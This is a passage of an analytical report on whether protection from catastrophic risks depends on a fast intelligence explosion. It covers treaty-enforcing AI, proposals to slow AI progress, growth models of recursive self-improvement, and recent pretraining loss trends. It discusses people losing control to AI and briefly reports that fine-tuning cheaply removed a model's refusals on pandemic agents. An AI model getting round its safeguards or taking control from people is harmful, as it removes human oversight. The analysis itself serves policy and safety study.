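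*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought, describes how countries might use this stability. Two countries could program their automated armies to obey a treaty, in a way that each could verify, or they could have "treaty bots" enforce it. A world government could form because one country or coalition had become stronger than everyone else combined, or because the major powers agreed they needed one. The comments on *The discount rate is not zero* include a similar proposal, in which states jointly build and inspect the AI systems that enforce their treaties. Each state would keep order on its own territory, as states mostly do already.

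Such a treaty would provide worldwide reach without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage. It might even have eased Stalin's worry about being outvoted under the Baruch plan. A hostile majority would have found it harder to turn an AI against him if the AI could enforce only the agreed text and Soviet engineers had inspected it. He might still have refused for other reasons.

Good goals matter much more when they are permanent. The Forethought paper notes that the same technology could give a dictator an army that is always loyal, and that two countries could permanently bind themselves to a treaty that both later regret. Gradual development gives people more time to find mistakes before they become permanent, as long as they don't make anything permanent too early.

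### What aligned superintelligence would not solve

The Forethought paper argues against the view that either misaligned AI takes over or aligned AI solves all our other problems, but it grants that aligned superintelligence could solve some of them. For example, AI could forecast better than the best human forecasters and help develop defensive technology. AI diplomats could exchange their countries' secrets to find a deal, then report only the deal and forget the rest.

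Other problems would arrive before aligned superintelligence did. AI that was good at biology but otherwise unremarkable might help someone make a pathogen, and a general with loyal robots could stage a coup without superintelligence. Some solutions are also possible only early on. The paper's examples include agreements to share power, presumably because whoever gains power will have little reason to share it afterwards. People would also still have to act on the AI's advice, and they could do so only as fast as human thinking and parliamentary schedules allowed.

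The paper predicts a fast explosion, with a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and argues that this would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years. This poses a problem for the popular argument that the explosion is what would make the world safe.

Many of the difficulties the paper describes come from speed. If the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that with only a day to decide, he and his colleagues would have taken a very different and far riskier course. A gradual route would leave time to reconsider decisions and learn from accidents. But taking fifty years instead of five would not remove the weapons themselves or make defense cheaper than attack. The paper calculates that one deadly insect-sized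 drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, and notes that a swarm currently costs much less than a defense against it.

### Slowing AI down on purpose

AI may not improve slowly on its own, so some people want to slow it deliberately. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, called for slower improvement in AI so that risk prevention could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November he published an outline for legislation (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026) with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

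The speed limit applies to the step in Good's argument where one machine designs the next. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successor. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

These delays are short compared with a gradual route. If it took ten generations of models to get from human level to superintelligence, a 90-day wait at each would add about two and a half years. That would rule out a week-long takeoff and give rivals time to catch up, but it would not spread the takeoff over decades. Amodei wrote in September that progress "will still seem fast". His proposal is probably better understood as a way to keep the option of going slower, since a company that must pause between generations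 can also decide not to resume.

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, instead of how quickly AI improves. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", and say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control to it.

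Limits like these could make the route to superintelligence fully gradual, because AI would advance only as fast as people learned to control it. But they might also permanently stop AI short of superintelligence, in which case any protection would have to come from weaker systems.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that superintelligence could reduce most other risks, so delaying it leaves people exposed to them for longer, especially to dangers from synthetic biology and nanotechnology. But delay also gives people more time to work on alignment. The paper concludes that delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and to raise it otherwise.

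Under the assumptions used earlier, a sudden singleton carries a 30 percent chance of permanent disaster, and the world faces a 20 percent risk per century until the singleton exists. Waiting ten years lowers the chance of survival by a little over 2 percent, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the 30 percent to about 28. Waiting fifty years lowers it by more than 10 percent, so the chance of disaster would have to fall below 22 percent. Ten extra years of research could plausibly achieve the smaller reduction. On these figures, a moderate delay seems better than none unless alignment research is nearly useless, but the case for a very long delay is much weaker.

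### Whether rivals would cooperate

Deliberate slowing and enforced treaties both depend on cooperation between rivals who stand to gain by cheating. The Forethought paper describes how, if caution slows growth, reckless countries get ahead and careful ones lower their standards to keep up. A country that expects to fall behind may also be tempted to go to war while it still has the advantage.

The companies that want to slow down show signs of this problem. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but observes that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, is winning the race, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei's answer to competition has been a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good safety practices and others copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits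 that this works better for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff because it induces other companies to race toward superintelligence too, while Anthropic's safety standards remain "woefully inadequate".

Neither criticism shows that a slowdown is impossible, and both writers would prefer stronger outside rules to company promises. For agreements between countries, the main reply is that AI makes them easier to verify. States cheat partly because they can't see what others are doing, and AI inspectors could watch factories and data centers without passing on unrelated secrets. Amodei wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. He also welcomes a hotline the two governments have agreed to set up for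 reporting incidents.

A hotline is a much smaller step than a jointly built AI with the power to stop either government. The countries would also need to trust the inspectors before the inspectors had earned it. A gradual route helps with this, since an inspection system could start with something minor and build a record over decades. But those decades would also give each side many more chances to defect. Whether the extra time helps on balance is a political question that we can't answer from growth rates.

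### Nielsen's argument that dangerous technology spreads anyway

In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) raises a different objection, which applies even if every AI company succeeds at alignment. He argues that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence gives people, whether or not the AI escapes their control. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking an AI for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. An aligned AI would refuse, but armies, open-source developers and idealists all want AI that finds the truth without restrictions, and anyone who builds such a system can also use it to find dangerous truths. Refusals are also easy to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an openly available model much more helpful for producing agents that could cause a pandemic.

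Some people would use a superintelligence's help to cause mass death. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that recruited more than 10,000 members, tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s, and by one historian's account police found enough of its sarin to kill over four million people. It killed only dozens because its attacks mostly went wrong. Nielsen worries that superintelligence would give such groups the competence Aum lacked. He also fears that AI might take only a few years to find one of Bostrom's "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, when people would have needed centuries. He therefore thinks much alignment work does harm, since it speeds up AI without making the world less vulnerable.

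Nielsen thinks the best reply is that society would adapt. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and control laboratory equipment, the police could look for cults, and AI would help all of them. He accepts that this approach has worked for thousands of inventions and will work for a while with AI. His first objection is that the reply assumes AI will improve slowly enough for institutions to keep up. He recalls Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

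That answer counts against a fast explosion but is much weaker against a gradual route. Nielsen's other answer is that attack can be easier than defense, and no slowdown will change that. If a recipe for destroying the world exists and has no countermeasure, institutions will need to keep everyone from finding or using it, so they will again need worldwide reach.

Shulman's protections answer part of this objection, because air filters and early detection work against a pathogen regardless of which AI designed it. They would help less against weapons nobody has foreseen. People who put alignment first could add that defenses built by human institutions only buy time, and that only an aligned superintelligence could make those defenses nearly perfect. Still, Nielsen's argument shows that alignment isn't enough by itself, because even a thousand well-behaved AI systems wouldn't protect anyone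 from one dangerous system unless somebody gave them the job and the means.

### Whether people would give AI the authority

People may not want to give AI the job of preventing risks. Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026) reported that Altman warned in early November 2026 against surrendering decision-making power to advanced AI. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he told the New York Times on November 18 that he and Brockman both consider handing control to AI a "terrible idea", though they differ on the risks and safeguards. He added that control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design.

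If even the people building superintelligence reject giving it control, voters and generals will presumably be harder to convince. That is a serious obstacle to any plan for AI to rule the world, however slowly the AI arrives. It matters less if AI only carries out limited tasks. For example, an AI could check whether a laboratory is growing smallpox, and people would decide what to do about its findings. Drexler expects competition to provide little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI, so he thinks people could use AI services while keeping authority over those decisions.

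Making the protection permanent is difficult because AI police that enforce a treaty for billions of years, and that nobody can switch off, are effectively a government. If people can switch them off, the protection lasts only as long as people want it, but that might be enough. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance per century that people abolish the system, and a 1 percent chance that a catastrophe follows before they restore it. The resulting risk is one in ten thousand per century, which would give humanity an expected survival time of a million years. This is much higher than Shulman's one in a million, but two thousand times lower than 20 percent.

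The opposite danger is that people will cede too much control to AI. The Forethought paper discusses the possibility that people will hand over one task after another, because AI does each one better, until they have little influence left. Gradual development makes this easier to overlook, since people may lose control without ever deciding to give it up.

### Which protections need superintelligence

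Defenses against disease, natural disasters and famine could probably work with AI well short of superintelligence. Much of the inspection that treaties need could too, if Bostrom is right that states already had most of the technology for surveillance in 2019. Slow takeoff and Drexler's services would both eventually lead to superintelligence, but weaker systems could provide much of the protection before then.

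Stopping a hostile superintelligence probably takes another superintelligence, or a great many systems nearly as good, but people would need this defense only if somebody had built a hostile one. Limits that kept all AI below that level, as OpenAI's might, would avoid the problem for as long as everyone respected them. Superintelligence may also be necessary to foresee dangers that nobody has thought of. The Forethought paper suggests that most future technological developments may be ones we haven't imagined, and a filter designed for germs wouldn't protect anyone from an unknown kind of physics experiment. An AI that could predict the result would have to exist before someone ran the experiment, but it could have taken a century to build.

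A critic who claims that protection depends on a fast intelligence explosion would therefore have to argue that governments will never accept effective inspection and limits on their own weapons, even with decades to negotiate and AI to verify the terms. The critic would also have to argue that defenses that need no agreement will fall short. This may be true, but it is mostly a prediction about governments, and doubts about the strong singularity hypothesis do very little to support it.

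## What growth models say about how fast and how far AI can improve itself

A superintelligence that prevents most risks has to reach some minimum level of intelligence, whether it rules the world or only checks that countries are keeping a treaty. Nobody has seen AI improve itself to that level, so writers on both sides rely on simple models of growth. They have mostly used these models to argue about how fast AI can improve itself, but the models also bear on the level it eventually reaches.

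### Bostrom's growth equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expresses the rate at which a system's intelligence rises as "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance." *Superintelligence 6*, a post from the reading group on his book, explains optimization power as the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance as how hard it is to make the system smarter. If the effort doubles and the difficulty stays the same, intelligence rises twice as fast.

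People supply nearly all the effort at first. After the crossover, the AI supplies most of it, and each gain in its intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. If recalcitrance stays constant and the AI devotes all its intelligence to improving itself, its intelligence grows exponentially. The equation doesn't fix the doubling time. Bostrom suggests it might be seconds in some scenarios, but thirty years would also fit.

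For growth faster than exponential, recalcitrance has to fall. Bostrom works through an example in which people have been improving a system with constant effort, and its intelligence has doubled every 18 months. This is roughly the pace of Moore's law, one version of which has computing power per dollar doubling every 18 months. Exponential growth from constant effort implies that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so a system twice as intelligent takes half as much effort to improve by one more unit. Suppose the system now reaches the crossover, where it contributes as much effort as people do. If I is its intelligence and equals 1 at that moment, then

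dI/dt = cI(1 + I), with c = (ln 2)/18 per month.

In the growth equation dI/dt = cI(1 + I), the 1 inside the brackets is people's effort and the I beside it is the system's own. The I outside the brackets comes from falling recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. If intelligence starts at 1, the solution is I/(1 + I) = ½e^(ct). Intelligence reaches 2 after 7.5 months, although the previous doubling took 18. The right side of the solution reaches 1 at 18 months, but the left side is below 1 for any finite intelligence. Intelligence in the model therefore becomes infinite at 18 months, after passing 1,000 shortly before.

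Bostrom offers this only as an illustration, and expects physical limits to stop the growth before it becomes infinite. The explosion comes almost entirely from his assumption about recalcitrance. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, works out the case where recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence. The extra effort and the extra difficulty then cancel out, and growth settles to a constant amount per year. If intelligence rose by an amount equal to its starting level every 18 months, a thousandfold gain would take about 1,500 years.

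Bostrom does discuss the possibility of rising recalcitrance, although Benthall says he never mentions it. Bostrom writes that a takeoff could be fast even if recalcitrance rose moderately, provided that effort grew quickly enough. He also admits that nobody knows much about how recalcitrance changes around the human level, so a slow takeoff is possible.

He does give several reasons to expect recalcitrance to be low at that stage. An AI that had just learned to read could absorb the whole internet. Its owners could buy thousands of times more computers. If the first human-level AI were a copy of a human brain running on a computer, engineers could simplify it to run faster. Thorstad finds these possibilities plausible, but doubts that the gains would be large or lasting enough to produce a superintelligence. He observes that humanity as a whole has already had the Library of Congress to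 read, and the gains have been limited.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* adds that developers will probably have used up these resources before AI reaches human level, since exploiting them doesn't take much intelligence. Companies did train language models on much of the internet, using enormous numbers of chips, when the models were still far worse than people at most work. Using the resources early makes a sudden jump less likely, but it doesn't lower the level AI finally reaches, because the same gains come sooner.

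Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight could produce superintelligence in one leap, or that AI might start improving rapidly once its general reasoning became good enough. Thorstad replies that these suggestions only restate the hope for an explosion, and that Bostrom gives no evidence for either.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, measures progress in generations of machines rather than months. His argument depends on a proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever a system becomes more intelligent, its ability to design other intelligent systems improves in proportion. If people can build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 generations, the newest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as a person.

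The thesis doesn't set the length of a generation. Forty-nine generations would take less than a year at one a week, but 245 years at five years each. Chalmers's argument for speed needs the separate premise that later machines will run on much faster hardware than the brain and will therefore design their successors more quickly.

He also defines "soon after" as "within decades". He thinks "within years" would be reasonable too, but chooses the longer period to be conservative. A takeoff lasting several decades would therefore fit his conclusion, even though this report counts it as gradual. So one of the two main philosophical defenses of an intelligence explosion contains an argument for superintelligence that doesn't require a fast explosion.

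Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines think faster but not necessarily better. If each new generation takes two years of its designers' working time and runs twice as fast as the one before, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but Chalmers sees little reason to think human brains are close to those limits.

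Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is rather thin. He points out that fairly small differences in design ability, such as between Alan Turing and an average person, seem to lead to differences in what people design as large as that between a computer and nothing important. Thorstad objects that one example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that the pattern will last through many generations of machines.

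Thorstad also objects that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so intelligence differs from design ability. Chalmers can restate his thesis in terms of design ability alone, and his paper shows how to make the same argument about any ability that helps create more of itself. Thorstad replies that the example then fails, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing's design ability and the average person's was small.

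These are good objections to the proportionality thesis, but a superintelligence could arise even if the thesis were false. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, and gives the example of a 10 percent gain that leads to a 5 percent gain, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Gains that keep halving never add up to more than about 21 percent. But if every generation instead adds the same amount, 10 percent of human intelligence, the machines become 100 times as intelligent as people after 990 generations, even though the percentage gains still shrink, from 10 to 9.1 to 8.3. To rule out superintelligence, and not merely delay it, a critic has to show that the gains shrink quickly enough to add up to very little.

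### Returns to research

More recent models treat AI research as an economic process. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI does on a given stock of computers. Better software has two effects on research. It provides more or better AI researchers, but it also means that people and machines have already made the easiest improvements. A simple model of both effects is

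dA/dt = kA^(1+p),

where k is the initial rate of progress. The sign of p depends on the returns to research, which are how much AI capability rises for each increase in research effort. Suppose that doubling A doubles the research effort. If the next percentage gain becomes only 1.4 times as hard, p is 0.5 and progress accelerates. If it becomes exactly twice as hard, p is zero and growth is exponential. If it becomes 2.8 times as hard, p is −0.5, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

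The table below shows how long AI would take to improve by various amounts if A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 per year. These figures are illustrative, not a forecast.

| Returns to research | First doubling | Tenfold gain | Hundredfold gain | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (p = 0.5) | 1.2 years | 2.7 years | 3.6 years | 3.9 years |
| Break-even (p = 0) | 1.4 years | 4.6 years | 9.2 years | 13.8 years |
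| Weak (p = −0.5) | 1.7 years | 8.6 years | 36 years | 122 years |

In the first two years, it would be hard to tell which row the world was in. But the last doubling, from 500 to 1,000, takes 19 days with strong returns and 37 years with weak ones. Weak returns still produce the thousandfold gain eventually, but too slowly to count as an explosion. If a tenfold gain were enough to prevent most risks, weak returns would delay it by only about six years.

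With very weak returns, however, a thousandfold gain takes about 2,000 years if p is −1 and a million years if p is −2. Growth has no mathematical limit in these cases, but it is too slow to protect people from the dangers of the next few centuries.

A true ceiling would affect every route equally. If the best possible software were only 50 times better than the software at the start, AI on the same computers would never make a hundredfold gain, however strong the returns. With strong returns and a hard limit at ten times the starting level, a fast explosion would end in less than three years, and AI might still be unable to prevent most risks. So in these models, a fast explosion is neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching a high level.

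*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, treats how fast AI software could improve and how far it could improve as separate questions. It builds on a 2025 paper by Eth and Davidson, who argued that AI able to do all AI research might set off a software intelligence explosion, in which better software leads to still better software. Eth and Davidson focused on the returns to research. The later model adds the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the diminishing benefit of adding researchers who work in parallel, and the distance between current software and the best possible. It leaves out hardware research and spending on computers, which Davidson's 2023 model included.

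In his Into AI Safety interview, Thorstad acknowledged that some models counter his view, including work from Epoch AI and people at Open Philanthropy, though he said he more often gets other kinds of responses. Whether these models predict an explosion depends largely on the value of p, which has to come from measurements of how much research it takes to improve software.

These models don't directly measure intelligence. Software that is a thousand times more efficient might run a thousand times as many AI researchers without making any of them cleverer. In a comment on *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper, one reader argues that AI supplying orders of magnitude more intellectual labor than humans could have much the same practical effect as AI that is orders of magnitude more intelligent.

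That seems right for many kinds of protection. A million competent AI inspectors could watch laboratories, screen DNA orders and look for weaknesses in software. But they might not be able to invent a treaty that hostile governments would accept, or see that an unprecedented experiment was dangerous. Chalmers similarly points out that an AI could keep getting better at programming without getting better at solving scientific or social problems, or at making peace. He suspects that enough abilities would improve together to make an explosion interesting, but calls this an open question.

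### The compute bottleneck

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that it would have to happen mostly on existing computers. AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a million of them would have to share the same chips. They might think of a thousand promising changes in an afternoon and then wait months to find out which ones worked.

Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, explains the arithmetic using an algorithm. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of its work but not the rest, they can never make it more than ten times faster. Likewise, a research project that requires 90 days of thinking followed by 10 days of computing would still take 10 days even if AI did the thinking instantly.

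The bottleneck is less serious the more easily thinking can replace computing, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution between the two. Suppose the two are equally important at the start and the number of computers never changes. If the elasticity is one half, infinitely many researchers would only double the pace of research. If it is 1, a hundred times as many researchers would make research ten times as fast. If it is greater than 1, adding researchers can speed up research without limit.

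A low elasticity is plausible if researchers can confirm many improvements only through large experiments, because better ideas can't then replace chips. People who expect an explosion can reply that better researchers choose better experiments and learn more from each, and that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. The point about software is less convincing if researchers have to keep testing their ideas on the largest systems they can build, since those systems grow as the software improves.

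Even a severe bottleneck mainly affects how fast AI improves, not the level it finally reaches. In the table's case with strong returns, a thousandfold gain took 3.9 years. If a shortage of computers kept research from ever going more than twice as fast as at the start, the same gain would take a little over sixty years, which would be gradual improvement rather than an explosion. In practice it would probably take less than sixty years, because people would keep building computers.

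### Thorstad's other reasons for doubt

The bottleneck argument is one of five reasons Thorstad gives for doubting the growth that the strong singularity hypothesis requires. Another is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He thinks sustained, accelerating growth through many orders of magnitude is so unusual that people should consider it unlikely until they have excellent evidence, which means more than showing that it is possible or offering a few suggestive considerations in its favor.

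A commenter on the *Summary* post replies that such growth may be less extraordinary than it sounds. Some analyses, including a 2020 paper by David Roodman, suggest that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the long run. If so, such growth would roughly continue the past pattern, and a large rise in machine intelligence would be a natural part of it.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to past population figures and forecast an infinite population on Friday, November 13, 2026. The population that day was a little over eight billion. The curve had fit the past well, but it couldn't show that people would start having fewer children as they became richer. A curve that fits the history of the economy, or of AI, might miss a similar change.

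Population nevertheless almost tripled after 1960. The forecasters were badly wrong about how fast it would grow, but a quantity can keep rising after it stops accelerating. The claim that AI will far surpass people over two centuries still needs evidence, but it is less extraordinary than the claim that this will happen in two years.

In the same comments, someone who appears to be Thorstad explains that he insists on sustained growth because without it, the result would be something like population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but nothing like crossing the edge of a black hole. Another commenter asks whether people wouldn't also have crossed such an edge if AI surpassed them and then grew exponentially for another 200 years. The commenter has a good point about preventing risks, because an AI needs enough ability to stop disasters, whether or not its arrival counts as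 a discontinuity.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and those that remain are deeper and warier. Keeping up Moore's law from 1971 to 2014, for example, took an eighteenfold increase in research effort. AI researchers might have better memories and learn faster, but Thorstad thinks they would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas would be harder to find no matter who looked for them.

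This argument is about the returns to research, and it is weaker against an explosion than it may seem. One commenter points out that AI's research output might grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, so that progress speeds up even though each doubling is harder than the last. The first row of the table shows this case. Thorstad notes that models by Davidson and Roodman already include diminishing research productivity. His argument would limit how far AI can improve itself only if ideas ran out or became so hard to find that the gains practically stopped.

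His fourth reason, physical constraints, could limit both how fast and how far AI can improve itself. Circuits overheat if engineers put too much energy through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Engineers can sometimes get around such limits with new materials or designs, but finding these takes time. Other limits come from the laws of physics, and engineers can't remove them.

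A physical limit would rule out a superintelligence able to prevent most risks only if it kept AI below the level of intelligence needed to do so. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human intelligence at very low power. A 100-megawatt data center uses as much power as about five million brains. This suggests that energy alone won't keep AI at the human level, although engineers may not know how to use the power as well as brains do.

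*Machine learning futures 6* (2016), a blog post about Bostrom's book, compares AI to machine tools. People long ago began making tools that could make other tools more precisely than human hands could. This led to a sort of explosion in precision, which went far beyond human ability before physical limits slowed it down. Infinite precision is impossible, but it is also unnecessary. An AI might similarly stop improving at a finite level that is still high enough to prevent most disasters.

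Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each, people used exponentially more computing power over time and got only linear improvements in performance. If intelligence in general behaves this way, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

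This argument depends on how one measures performance. Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, are logarithmic. Each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers observes that if his argument for an explosion works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some other, perhaps logarithmic, measure. He therefore limits it to measures that fit our intuitive judgments of intelligence reasonably well.

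Some jobs, however, have a natural measure, such as how many days ahead forecasters can predict the weather. Suppose each extra day took ten times as much computing power. Ten more days would then take ten billion times as much, and calling the result "exponentially more intelligent" wouldn't extend the forecast any further. If foreseeing new dangers is like forecasting the weather, AI may never do it far in advance, whether it develops quickly or slowly. For someone hoping that AI will protect humanity for a billion years, this is the most serious of Thorstad's five reasons. It is much less serious for protections such as air filters, which don't require anyone to predict the next pathogen.

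### Whether Moore's law supports Bostrom's example

Thorstad's most specific criticism of Bostrom concerns his example in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance has been falling in inverse proportion to intelligence, arguing that an 18-month doubling would roughly match historical rates of improvement. Thorstad answers that people achieved those rates by greatly increasing their effort, and that machines didn't become twice as intelligent every time their hardware doubled. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising strongly, in which case Bostrom's model would not give even exponential growth.

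The point about effort is weak because recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence, not one more doubling. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it rose about three millionfold. By the end, each doubling took eighteen times as much research but added about three million times as many transistors, so the research needed per additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 150,000. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, and research effort were proportional to intelligence, growth would still be hyperbolic, with p at about 0.8.

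Thorstad's more important point is that hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, although the number of transistors in the best circuits grew by that factor, from 3,500 to 114 billion. If each doubling of transistors instead adds the same amount of intelligence, then intelligence rose at a steady pace while effort increased eighteenfold, so recalcitrance did rise, as Thorstad says. Better hardware alone would then be a poor basis for an intelligence explosion and a slow, expensive way to reach a high level of intelligence, though better software might still do more.

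Unless people agree on how intelligence depends on hardware, Moore's law can't show that an intelligence explosion is coming, or what level of intelligence machines would reach if their hardware kept improving for a century.

### Limits on foresight

Benthall argues that it is hard for an AI to get better at prediction by modifying itself. An AI needs prediction for almost everything it might do, from making better AI to foreseeing dangers.

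Benthall models prediction with Bayes's theorem, a rule for updating one's confidence in a hypothesis when new data arrive. A system that follows this rule can improve its predictions in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, but only until the calculation is exact. It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It can start with better beliefs about which hypotheses are likely, but it has no intelligent way of choosing those beliefs without data. Or it can get better data, which means interacting with the world. Benthall concludes that an AI can't set off an intelligence explosion just by rewriting its own software, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who has access to data.

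The argument shows that limits exist, but not that they are close. An AI might reason far better than any person and still fall well short of perfect calculation, and its owners could buy it more hardware. People also often fail to use the data they have well. For example, the physicists who underestimated the Castle Bravo explosion might have avoided their mistake by reasoning better about lithium.

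But they might also have needed to measure how that isotope behaved, and Benthall's point about data is strongest in cases like this. A more intelligent system can choose better experiments and learn more from each one, but somebody still has to do them, and some take years, such as following the effects of a new drug or watching how an ecosystem responds to an engineered organism. An AI that became superintelligent in a week would have to start with the data people had already collected, while one that took fifty years to reach the same level of reasoning could also use fifty more years of experiments.

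## Measured AI progress and tests of AI doing AI research

Much of the skeptics' evidence comes from two studies of what people gained by adding researchers or computing power. Both cover years before AI could do any AI research. People can now directly measure AI research done by AI. They made more of these measurements in 2026 than in all earlier years combined, but the results don't all support the same conclusion.

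### The evidence from chips and computing power

The eighteenfold figure Thorstad uses for Moore's law comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided chip companies' research spending by skilled workers' wages to get an effective number of researchers. While that number rose, the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35 percent a year, so each researcher contributed an eighteenth as much growth in 2014 as in 1971. The paper also found declines in research productivity in farming, medicine and the economy as a whole.

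The series stops before large language models existed and doesn't cover AI software. It also looks less discouraging when measured in doublings. The number of transistors doubled more than 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, or roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort. If AI software responded to research that well, progress would accelerate once AI did its own research.

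Thorstad draws on *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) for the point that performance in five fields rose only linearly as computing power grew exponentially. Computing power explained between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement in each field.

Two of those fields, protein folding and weather forecasting, have since changed a great deal. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) described an AI that predicted most structures in a blind test with about the accuracy of laboratory measurements. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) reported that an AI beat the leading conventional system on 90 percent of the measures tested. The AI made a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, while the conventional system needs a supercomputer.

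Both systems learned from decades of data that other people had collected at great expense, so they weren't as cheap as they look. Further gains with the new methods may again take exponentially more computing power. The finding by Thompson and colleagues seems to hold while people keep improving one method. A machine good at research would presumably look for better methods, and the finding doesn't show how often those will come along.

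### Why OpenAI's models suddenly got better at prediction

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures that at first sight look like the start of an intelligence explosion. They concern pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. The figures use a measure called the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with a short sentence. After "I really like", the model gives some probability to the actual next word, "chocolate". The loss is the average, over every token in the test, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token.

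In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most other AI techniques only harness the intelligence that this training produces. He reports the loss for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The losses in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the probability the model typically gave to the right token.

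| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

METR, a research organization that tests AI capabilities, fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that on these lines the loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take OpenAI almost seven years at the earlier rate and one year at the later rate. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the later rate at four to ten times the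 earlier one, depending on how one fits the trend.

This is roughly what one would expect to see if AI had begun to speed up its own development, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more ordinary explanation and calls it "the null hypothesis to beat". On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and trained on the computers it had accumulated in the meantime. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Any improvement after such a long flat period looks steep. The loss has fallen by about 0.06 a year on average since GPT-3.5, and if gw is right, that average is a better guide to the underlying pace than either of METR's lines.

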